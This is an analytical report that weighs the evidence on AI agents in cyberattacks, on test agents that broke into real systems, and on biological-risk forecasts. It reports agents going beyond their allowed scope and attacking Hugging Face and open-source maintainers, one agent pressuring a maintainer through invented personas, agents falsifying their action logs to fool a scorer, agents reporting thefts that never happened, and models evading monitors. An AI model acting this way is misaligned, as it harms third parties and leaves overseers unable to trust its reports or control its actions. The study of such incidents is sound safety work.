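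Anthropic published no transcripts, which would have been much better evidence. It also left out the victims' names and the indicators of compromise, technical traces that other defenders could have looked for in their own systems. Xakep's *Эксперты сомневаются, что Claude Code мог использоваться для автоматизированных атак* (2025) quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who took the complete absence of these indicators as a sign that Anthropic did not want to be caught out. Others called Anthropic's report marketing.

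Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get results from models that other users could not, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. TechRadar asked Anthropic for comment but had not received an answer by publication. Tentler's objection looks weaker now that models have taken over whole simulated networks in AISI's tests. Beaumont's objection still holds, because later models' abilities don't show what Claude did in September 2025.

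Critics also pointed to the low success rate, which is a reason to doubt how effective the campaign was, but an attack carried out without human help can also fail. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, told Live Science that the attacks were trivial and that the novelty was how far the AI coordinated them (*Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*). Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but thought Anthropic had probably overstated the AI's autonomy.

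Some later accounts drop Anthropic's qualifications. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, refers to "the first documented autonomous cyber attack, in September 2025", apparently meaning this campaign. Anthropic claimed that the attack ran *largely* without human intervention.

### Records from attackers' servers

Some of the best evidence from 2026 comes from data recovered from machines that attackers failed to secure. Between December 2025 and February 2026, a single operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies using two commercial AI systems, which executed more than 5,000 commands. Express Computer's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* reports that researchers learned how the attack worked from material they recovered from the attacker's servers.

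Many of the autumn's attacks involved ARTEX, an open-source security-testing framework released in July. ARTEX has no model of its own. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, it connects to models such as Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi and gives them tools and tasks. Its developer withdrew it in October after reports of misuse, but copies still circulate.

The security company Check Point found ten ARTEX installations that exposed their full databases, including the operators' instructions and the agents' messages. The table combines details from IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) and Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026).

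| What the operator wanted | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates for signing iPhone apps | 10 unofficial app-signing services, about two weeks | More than 300 certificates, three of them usable |
| Logins for a mobile game | 13 websites, about five days | More than 190,000 logins, of which perhaps 6,000 still worked |
| Cryptocurrency | 292 objectives, four days | 230 security findings and no money |

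In the certificate campaign, the operator mostly asked about progress and about which target was closest to being compromised. The agents found the certificates and tested them on their own. Check Point estimates that the models cost $700 to $1,500, or roughly $230 to $500 per usable certificate.

The cryptocurrency agents broke into databases and ran their own code on other people's machines. One of them found exposed cloud credentials and used them to alter a file that a cryptocurrency service distributed, without being told to attack that way. But some agents reported successful thefts because a server had returned "success", when the attacker's wallet was still empty. IT-Online reports 400,791 agent messages with no further prompting after the operator set the goals. But according to Spider's Web, the operator let the agents look for new victims when the first attempts made no money,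 so a human made at least one more decision.

These records are good evidence that agents can do most of the technical work of real attacks on poorly protected targets, but much weaker evidence that they can achieve the attacker's goals. Check Point sells security products and benefits from alarm about AI, but it would have little reason to invent a campaign that made no money.

### The autumn attacks on governments

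There is much less public evidence for three attacks that drew wide attention in October and November 2026. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) covers the attack on the European Commission. For the attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, the table uses LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. For the attack in Canada, it uses Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) and Cybernews' *Hackers use AI to steal 125K sensitive files from Canadian government*.

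| Target | Officials' description | Stated basis for the AI claim | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, detected 22 October | An "AI generated cyber campaign" with a publicly available tool | The Commission's investigation | Several applications offline; no evidence of a breach affecting staff as a whole |
| UK Department for Work and Pensions, late November | An "AI-enabled attack" | The "speed and nature of the activity" and later inquiries | Benefit and pension services offline; no evidence so far of lost customer data |
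| Canada's export-permit system, discovered 25 November | Activity that "appears to be" the work of attackers with AI-enabled tools | Not stated | At least 125,000 files stolen; about 4,600 people or organisations affected |

Of the three statements, the Commission's is the firmest and Canada's the most cautious. The Commission's spokesman did not name the tool, but Politico reported that CERT-EU, which protects EU institutions, had detected ARTEX. The British claim rests partly on speed, which is a weak sign of AI because conventional attack programs are also fast. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that the government was "confirming" the use of AI, but it has not identified the tools. IBTimes UK warns against treating the government's assessment as a completed forensic finding.

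The Jakarta Post describes all three as "AI-assisted cyberattacks". The term matches what officials have said, but it covers anything from a model that scanned for weaknesses to one that ran the whole intrusion. None of the governments has said how much the AI did. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) points out that Canada's statement did not link its breach to the other two.

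### What each observer can miss

The ten exposed databases are a tiny sample of the 2,557 systems on which Check Point found signs of ARTEX, and they come from careless operators. More skilled attackers may get better results and leave fewer traces. The number of installations is also a poor measure of the number of attackers. The internet-scanning company Censys counted 1,465 exposed ARTEX consoles, but about 650 were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*.

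A model provider's evidence is limited in a different way, because it sees only the use of its own model. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that the attackers who stole data from two South Korean financial institutions in the autumn used DeepSeek as their main model and also ran Claude Code and Grok. Anthropic could have seen only their use of Claude. The same limit applies to GTG-1002. If Claude did 85 of every 100 steps that Anthropic could see, and the operators did another 50 by hand or with other tools, Claude's share of all the steps would be 57%.

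Failed attacks are even harder to count. A company that blocks an intruder has little reason to announce it, and may never learn that an AI was involved. Public cases therefore overstate how often such attacks succeed. Anthropic's report is unusual in including the number of targets as well as the number of successes, which is possible because a provider can see when its model fails.

### Whether the attacks would have happened anyway

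AI can do most of the work in an attack that people would have carried out without it. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but said that the weaknesses exploited were not new and that the AI tools gave attackers no ability that ordinary tools lacked. The AI tools changed the speed, persistence and cost of attacks. Microsoft likewise found that ARTEX adds no new techniques, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*.

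Familiar techniques can still do more damage if AI lets attackers make more attempts. Suppose a gang used to attack ten companies a month and breach 5% of them, and with AI it attacks 100 a month and breaches 2%. Its expected number of breaches rises from 0.5 to 2 a month. AI would then account for three-quarters of the gang's breaches, but an investigator could not tell from any one breach whether it would have happened without AI.

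Industry-wide totals could reveal such an effect. Reuters surveyed 16 companies that respond to attacks, insure against them or sell related technology. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* reports that most saw sharp rises in October 2026, often of 30–100%. Rapid7's incidents rose 41% from the previous October, but the number of severe incidents stayed level. Sophos and Huntress saw no increase.

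The rise is consistent with AI making attacks cheaper, but it has other possible causes. In October, researchers disclosed serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. They had used AI to find the flaws, which would have helped attackers whether or not the attackers used AI agents. Counts of requests for help can also exaggerate the rise, because a victim that one overloaded firm turns away will call another and may be counted twice.

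News coverage makes it even harder to tell which attacks used AI. *What happened in Black October?*, by Wilson, discusses a $6.3 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance alongside AI-driven hacking. Many people blame a North Korean group for the theft, but that does not show whether the group used AI.

### What a quiet period shows

People sometimes argue that a model can't be very dangerous because no catastrophe followed its release. The strength of this argument depends on how often a dangerous model would cause one. If it would cause one a month on average, the chance of three months without a catastrophe would be only 5% (e⁻³), so three such months would be strong evidence that the model isn't dangerous. If it would cause one a year on average, the chance would be 78% (e⁻⁰·²⁵), so they would be weak evidence.

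When safeguards or limited access restrict a model, as with Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, a lack of disasters is evidence about the model and its restrictions together. It is weaker evidence about the model's capability alone, or about what would happen if someone stole the model or an equally capable one became free to download.

In the ARTEX databases, the researchers saw safeguards block requests only when an operator was using Claude Opus 5.5, and that operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. The safeguards kept Opus 5.5 from doing some of the work but did not end the campaign. Models from the DeepSeek Flash family were the most common across the ten installations, so these attacks mostly show what cheap, widely available models can do. They probably understate what an attacker could do with the strongest models.

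Serious harm may also stay hidden, because successful spies have reason to avoid notice. Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 had handed its access to other teams for longer operations.

### A record that would show autonomy

A convincing record would include every timestamped message, model output, command and error from the operator's first instruction onward, across all the models and tools the attackers used. Investigators would then compare it with the victim's logs, because an agent's report of success can be false, as the empty cryptocurrency wallet shows.

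Assessing autonomy also requires judging how much each human decision mattered. An operator might send 12 messages in two weeks, 11 asking for progress and one pointing out the flaw that gave access to the network. Judged by message count, the attack would look almost fully autonomous, even though it depended on that hint. A claim of autonomy is weaker if there is evidence that people supplied the exploit, repaired failed steps or picked the one promising lead out of many false ones, or that a fixed script set the order of the steps.

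Comparing the attack with the same group's earlier campaigns would help show what AI changed. If the group used to need six people and three weeks to break into similar companies, and now needs one person and two days, AI probably made a large difference. If it was always that fast, the agents may only have replaced older software. Anthropic compared GTG-1002 with attacks it had reported that summer, in which people were more closely involved, but it did not say the same group was behind both. Investigators could also rerun the agents on a copy of the victim's network with only the original instruction. If the agents succeeded repeatedly, that would be strong evidence that the later human messages were unnecessary.

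The cyberattacks above don't show whether anyone has used AI in a biological attack. In its ranking of evidence, SecureBio treats the first AI-assisted biological incidents as still to come, which suggests that it knew of no confirmed case at the time. A case would be hard to confirm because a chatbot's advice leaves no trace in an outbreak, so investigators would need the perpetrator's devices or the provider's chat records.

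## Judging intent when agents exceed their instructions

People directed the attacks on governments and companies, but in several incidents that came to light in July 2026, AI agents taking tests broke into real systems outside the test, or tried to, without anyone asking for an attack. Observers have variously called this behaviour cheating, malice and innocent persistence, and each description needs different evidence.

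### Four findings

| Finding | Evidence it needs | What else could explain that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent caused an unauthorised outcome | Logs that trace the damage to the agent's actions | A person or another program took the decisive step |
| It knew of the limit | A clear instruction, and signs that the agent took it into account | The limit was vague, or the agent mistook a real system for a simulated one |
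| It broke the limit to reach its assigned goal | The behaviour stops when it no longer helps with the task | The reason the agent gives is not the real cause |
| It holds a lasting goal of its own | The same aim in unrelated tasks, unprompted, even at a cost to the assigned work | A habit from training, or requests from other agents |

Here, saying the model "knew" about the limit means only that this information was available to it and affected what it wrote or did, whether or not it understands rules as a person does.

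An agent that deletes a shared folder because nobody told it the folder was shared fits only the first description. The fourth description matters most for predicting what a model will do elsewhere. If an agent breaks rules only to finish impossible tasks, its developer can reduce the danger by fixing the tasks, but that would not be enough for an agent with an aim of its own.

### The Hugging Face breach

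In the week of 7 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, an exploit-writing benchmark. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, and the attackers got into private database records and code repositories. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

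The share of agents that took part depends on which agents are counted. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 that took part were 3.5% of them, which is a better guide to the chance that any one agent ends up in such an attack. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in, which is a better guide to what happens once agents are in contact with others that are planning one.

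Nobody disputes that the agents caused an unauthorised outcome, but it was less clear at first whether they knew it was unauthorised. In late July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and might not have considered its work cheating. A Hugging Face employee who had helped write the company's analysis said the agent was not trying to break things and had been fairly cautious.

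METR's later evidence contradicts the claim that the agents did not know the attack was off limits. Their instructions allowed them to use only one specified vulnerability in the target program, and in their written reasoning, agents often acknowledged that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. It ran these checks on samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so the results show that such awareness was common but not exactly how common.

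A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to do so.

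### Why METR thinks the agents wanted to understand the scoring

OpenAI first said that the models were looking for solutions to the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many of the models had been given tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way.

METR had two main records, the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. It used AI agents to read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every motive those 100 expressed.

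| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several motives. When the AI reviewers had to pick a main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for roughly 30%. Sampling error on the 60% is about 10 percentage points. The labelling error is unknown and may well be larger, since METR had no time to check the labels carefully and found these two motives hard to tell apart.

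The agents' behaviour supports METR's reading more strongly than the labels do. Well before the attack, agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings they were supposed to capture, so they had little need to steal an answer key. But they thought the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the string by the wrong route. They therefore spent days looking for ways to make a false solution look genuine, and that work led to the attack on Hugging Face. One important coordinator appeared to lose interest when other agents found no link between Hugging Face and the test's targets, although its run ended soon afterwards, perhaps for another reason.

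The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, and METR believes the agents could have passed just by submitting the strings. A false belief can therefore explain behaviour that would otherwise look pointless or suggest some further aim.

At least 20% of the agents in METR's transcripts showed clear interest in altering the record of their actions, and in 96 transcripts an agent succeeded in doing so in small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated purpose was to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents also often reasoned about avoiding automated security checks, but seldom about avoiding detection by people. However, some gave malicious files harmless-sounding descriptions, which could mislead a person even if the agent didn't intend that.

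### How certain this reading is

METR's three-person team spent six days at OpenAI. There were over a thousand very long transcripts, too many for the team to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. Sol made mistakes that the team took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, so the analysis may be too charitable to the agents. Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the team.

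METR estimates it had records of a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the text notes otherwise. METR estimates it used about $400,000 worth of free model access from OpenAI.

The most serious limitation is that METR could not run the main model again, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. Investigators could study what the agents wrote and did, but they could not test whether the agents would have left Hugging Face alone if their tasks had been solvable or if they had known how the scorer worked. METR's account of the motive is well supported, since the reasoning, the messages and the earlier projects are consistent with one another, but nobody has tested it by experiment.

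### Whether the agents had a lasting goal

Some of the evidence suggests that agents had a goal beyond the assigned task. Agents shared discoveries that did not help them and ran experiments that could ruin their own chances. One still had a very large budget when others urged it to end its run early because of what they might learn. It agreed after reasoning that its own chances might already be close to zero.

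Volunteering would be strange if each agent cared only about passing its own test. But some volunteers had little to lose, because they thought the scorer would fail them anyway. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so the volunteers may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own because it judged the danger to its task too great.

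According to CyberScoop, OpenAI traced the behaviour's origins to more than two months before the July breach and called it a failure of alignment as much as of security. This makes a one-off accident less likely, but it doesn't establish that the agents had a lasting goal, because a habit reinforced in training would also recur. METR's inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The evidence for a lasting goal is therefore weak, and nobody has properly looked for it.

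OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". In its earlier statement, OpenAI said the agents acted to solve the evaluation. The two descriptions are compatible, because an agent can try to get a passing score in a way that defeats the purpose of the test.

### The incidents at AISI and Anthropic

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case with less communication between agents and vaguer limits. In July 2026 the institute carried out 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

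That is 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 for Sol. If the runs were independent and the models equally prone to such behaviour, a split at least this unfavourable to Mythos 5 would happen about 2% of the time. But the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one long effort by one agent, which also left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence of a difference between the models than it would be if the runs were independent.

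In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. This suggests it expected people to object. But nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering or to use the internet only for downloading tools, and AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real. The evidence that it knew of a limit is weaker here than in the Hugging Face case.

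AISI believes the agents were trying to complete their task. Some faulty prompts led agents to think they could succeed only by going outside the test. But agents also did this in other runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended, so impossible tasks may encourage the behaviour but are not its only cause.

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets. The set-up made the attacks possible, but most of the runs had the same access and went as planned, so the set-up alone can't explain why some agents deceived people.

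Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. This establishes that the models did something unauthorised, but the misconfiguration makes it harder to infer that they knew it. An agent that mistakes a real company for part of its exercise has not knowingly broken a limit. Investigators would need to know what the agents were told about the targets, and whether they carried on after seeing signs that the targets were real.

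### Two tests with opposite rankings

To estimate propensity, evaluators put models in the same tempting situation many times. OpenAI and AISI both did this with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and got opposite rankings. AISI's figures in the table come from The Next Web's reporting in late September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes both set-ups. This assumes that OpenAI's percentages come from the test the card calls ExploitGym Honeypot.

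| | OpenAI's scope test | AISI's supply-chain test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Very hard exploit-writing problems | Hard cyber challenges that earlier attempts had failed |
| Temptation | A planted internal service that is not an authorised target | Internet access that seems to be on by accident |
| What counts | Going beyond the authorised target | An unrequested attack on a supplier of open-source software |
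| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.2% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0% | 29.2% |

AISI's test was entirely simulated, with other AI models supplying the results of each action. Both tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards, so safeguards probably don't explain the reversal, but they can reverse a ranking in other comparisons. If one model attempts attacks five times as often as another, but its filters stop 95% of them and the other's stop only half, the first product would carry out half as many attacks as the second, even though its underlying model has the greater propensity to attack.

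The differences between the scenarios are a better explanation. AISI ran another comparison that changed only the wording of the limits. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they more explicitly ruled it out, Astra did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). The 12% is lower than the 29.2% reported later, presumably because AISI changed the scenario or the way it counted. Astra may therefore be better than Sol at obeying a clear limit but more inclined to treat anything the instructions don't mention as allowed. OpenAI describes a similar problem in ordinary coding, where models assume that an action is allowed unless someone has unambiguously prohibited it.

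Skill may also matter, because The Next Web's figures are for completed attacks. If Sol tried in 40% of runs and completed a sixth of its attempts, it would score 6.7%. If Astra tried in 35% and completed five-sixths, it would score 29.2% despite trying less often. These attempt rates are invented, but they show why evaluators should report attempts and completed attacks separately.

OpenAI's test also resembles the Hugging Face incident, after which the company put more effort into training models to stay within their authority. A model may have learned to leave internal services alone but not open-source projects. OpenAI warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Even on the same test, no failures in 500 runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.7%.

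Two other comparisons favour Astra. When OpenAI gave both models access to a planted message board containing unauthorised instructions, Sol followed them 52% of the time and Astra never did. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. That gap is too large to be chance, but it is much smaller than the gap on the scope test. Astra was also flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials. Astra seems to have improved in general, but how much depends heavily on the situation.

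### Stated reasoning

Much of the evidence about what a model knew and why it acted comes from its chain of thought, the text it writes before acting. This text can be misleading even when the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. In some of OpenAI's tests, adding a hint changed Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a different justification that appeared independent of the hint, so someone who read only that text would have misidentified the cause.

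Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. When OpenAI told models to follow arbitrary rules there, such as avoiding certain words, and compared reasoning of similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. Astra's reasoning is also often shorter and contains less about misbehaviour. When instructed to, Astra could sometimes evade the systems that monitor it. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning needed for a hard problem inside unrelated text.

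The reasoning in the Hugging Face case is probably more trustworthy than this might suggest. The agents put much effort into falsifying the record of their actions but showed no sign of trying to change their chain of thought, even though a scorer that read the full transcript would have seen it. They also wrote many things that made them look bad. Agents' reasoning may be less trustworthy in future incidents, so investigators will need to rely more on what agents do when conditions change.

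### Awareness of being tested

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs when it thinks the situation is real and never when it suspects a test. Evaluators will measure a rate of 1% if the model suspects a test half the time, but only 0.1% if it does so 95% of the time, which is a twentieth of the rate they want to know.

Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Actual awareness may be more common, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. In OpenAI's coding simulation, the rate of mentioning evaluation was 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.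 This makes awareness a less likely explanation for the difference, although the check can't detect awareness that the models did not express.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model's behaviour look worse. In AISI's supply-chain test, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes pointed out real flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that nobody could be hurt, the 29.2% is much weaker evidence about how it would act in real projects. The same ability might have helped it avoid a planted trap in OpenAI's test, so awareness could raise one score and lower the other. But models can also mistake real environments for simulated ones. AISI points out that in earlier incidents, other developers' models said that parts of a real environment were simulated, then acted on them.

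### The comparison with ape language research

Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticise research on whether AI models scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. They compare it to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. Some of those researchers emphasised striking episodes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water" and "bird" when it saw a swan, but later analysis suggested that much of the apes' signing imitated their trainers. Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming similarly relies too much on anecdotes, uses too few control conditions, has weak theory, and too readily describes models in terms of human beliefs and desires.

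One reply to the critique is that a single case can be enough for safety purposes. The maintainer who received malicious code from a Mythos 5 agent had to deal with it whatever the agent's motive. This is a good defence of reporting incidents and of the finding that an agent caused an unauthorised outcome. It does not support claims about lasting goals, which the critique is mainly about.

A second reply is that the evidence has improved since 2025. AISI's two sets of about 500 runs differed only in their instructions. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. It never did so in 20,000 control runs, where the prompt explained the harm that false data would do. The original rate would have produced about 34 cases, so the explanation almost certainly made a difference. The result is also evidence against Astra aiming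 to do harm, since an agent with that aim would have had no reason to stop when told of the harm.

The critique still applies to part of METR's investigation. AI reviewers picked out a few interesting passages from an enormous record, and these often express excitement or a wish to help "peers". Such language may reflect how the model learned to write more than what drives its behaviour. METR's case is most convincing where it relies on how hundreds of agents spent their time.

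### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Investigators could recreate the Hugging Face situation with a sealed copy of the outside site and change one condition at a time. If they made every task solvable and the break-ins stopped, the agents had probably been trying to pass an impossible test. Another group would get impossible tasks but be told that the scorer checks only the final string. On METR's reading, these agents should have little reason to attack Hugging Face. If they attacked it anyway, the motives that METR's reviewers tagged less often, such as collecting credentials, would become more important explanations.

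A third group would get an explicit ban on outside systems. AISI's result suggests that a ban would prevent most attacks. Any attacks that still occurred would be especially informative, because unclear instructions could not explain them. In a fourth group, each agent would work alone, to show how much the attacks depended on requests and encouragement from other agents.

Testers could look for a lasting goal by giving the same model unrelated, unscored work in which extra access has no benefit, such as summarising documents. If the model still collected credentials or recruited other agents, its behaviour would be hard to explain as an attempt to pass a test. Testers would also need to examine its training, since a habit learned in training could produce the same result. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

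Testers would need about 120 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the attack rate from 30% to 15%. Agents that read each other's messages do not count as separate runs, so testers would need about 120 separate groups per condition, though each could be much smaller than the original group.

Testers could estimate how much awareness of the simulation affects behavior by truthfully telling half the groups that everything outside the test is simulated. If this changed the attack rate a lot, results from models that had guessed it on their own would be a poor guide to real use. If it changed the rate little, either awareness matters less than many people fear or the agents had already guessed. Testers could find out which by repeating the comparison with a more realistic simulation.

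## Expert forecasts and models of risk

Tests and trials measure what a model can do, or what people can do with it, under set conditions. The chance of serious harm also depends on how many people want to cause it, what else they need, whether safeguards and defences stop them, and how much damage a successful attempt would do. Researchers can measure little of this directly, especially in biology. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that key evidence about malicious actors and the technical obstacles they face is confidential, and that testing is often ruled out as too dangerous. Researchers therefore ask experts for probabilities, or build models that combine expert judgement with whatever data exist.

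### The risk formula

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, written for the organisation SaferAI, calculate risk as a product of three terms:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

Suppose a model raises attackers' success rate at one step from 10% to 20%. They must then get past the remaining obstacles, and each successful attack does $1 million of damage.

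| Attempts per year | Chance of passing the remaining obstacles | Successes per year, before and after | Extra damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.002 → 0.004 | $2,000 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.1 → 0.2 | $100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1 → 2 | $1 million |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50 → 100 | $50 million |

The model doubles the risk in every row, but the extra damage ranges from $2,000 to $50 million. Even when attempts are rare, the extra damage can be large if each success is harmful enough. If each success did $10 billion of damage, the model would add $20 million in expected damage a year even with two attempts and a 1% chance of passing the other obstacles. Biological misuse is closer to this case, and ordinary cybercrime is closer to the last row.

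If a twofold uplift in the chance of success also leads twice as many people to try, the risk rises fourfold. Safeguards that keep nine in ten attackers from using the model remove 90% of the extra harm, but none of the harm that attackers could already do without it.

The remaining obstacles depend on who is attacking. CSIS describes AI as supplying some of the resources an attacker lacks. For instance, researchers used AI in 2026 to design viruses that infect only bacteria, made nearly 300 of them and found 16 that worked, but they also needed specially trained models, expert staff and extensive laboratory screening. A model like theirs could greatly help a well-equipped laboratory while barely helping a novice.

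### A forecast of epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 and how various developments would change that probability.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate |
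|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to do so, but strong safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

If the annual probability of an event that kills at least 100,000 people rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, expected deaths would rise by at least 1,200 a year (1.2% of 100,000). These figures are judgements, and no one has measured any of the probabilities behind them.

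Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. There are good reasons not to conclude from this that the risk is now 1.5%.

A conditional forecast reflects everything the forecaster infers from the condition. An expert asked to assume that AI has matched the virologists by early 2026 may also infer that AI is advancing faster than expected in other ways, and raise the estimate for that reason. The 1.5% therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the ability the test measures.

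A later survey also gives little sign of a fivefold rise. Parry and colleagues put a similar question to 77 people after o3 had passed the test, and the median answer was again 0.3%. The respondents were different, and the question was slightly broader because it also covered outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. But if the test result justified a fivefold increase, the answers should probably have been higher. Individual answers differed greatly, with a quarter of respondents giving 0.005% or less and a quarter giving 1% or more.

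Experts had little evidence to work with. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research then available, found that studies were often speculative or limited in their methods. Forecasters have since underestimated how well models would do on the virology test and overestimated how much they would help novices in the Active Site trial. A high test score therefore seems to be a weaker sign of practical help than many experts assumed. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk and nine raised it.

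Parry and colleagues also asked how the risk would change if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The median estimate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%, but the question covered laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks. If accidents made up 0.2 percentage points of both estimates, the estimated risk from attacks would have risen fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%.

The estimate for safeguards is just as conditional. Going from 1.25% to 0.4% removes about 90% of the increase, but the experts were asked to assume that frontier models stay proprietary, that developers stop users from getting around refusals, and that major economies require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Current protections are weaker than this. Developers now release capable open-weight models, and CSIS reported in 2026 that an update to the US screening framework, due the previous August, was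 still unfinished.

### Whether laboratory skill can be put into words

Forecasts of biological risk depend partly on whether a model can put tacit knowledge into words, because the lack of that knowledge is one of the main obstacles novices face.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and earlier efforts to document how to produce viruses. From these cases they identify elements of success that a language model can describe. They then questioned three models from 2024 and report that all three gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus.

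The bomber's success shows that difficult practical chemistry is possible outside a professional laboratory. But it is one case, chosen because it succeeded, and people who try and give up leave few records. Chemistry also doesn't require keeping cells alive for weeks. The conversations with the models are evidence that the advice was accurate when knowledgeable people asked for it and judged it, but not that a novice could follow it. In the Active Site trial, novices with newer models completed the full sequence of tasks no more often than controls.

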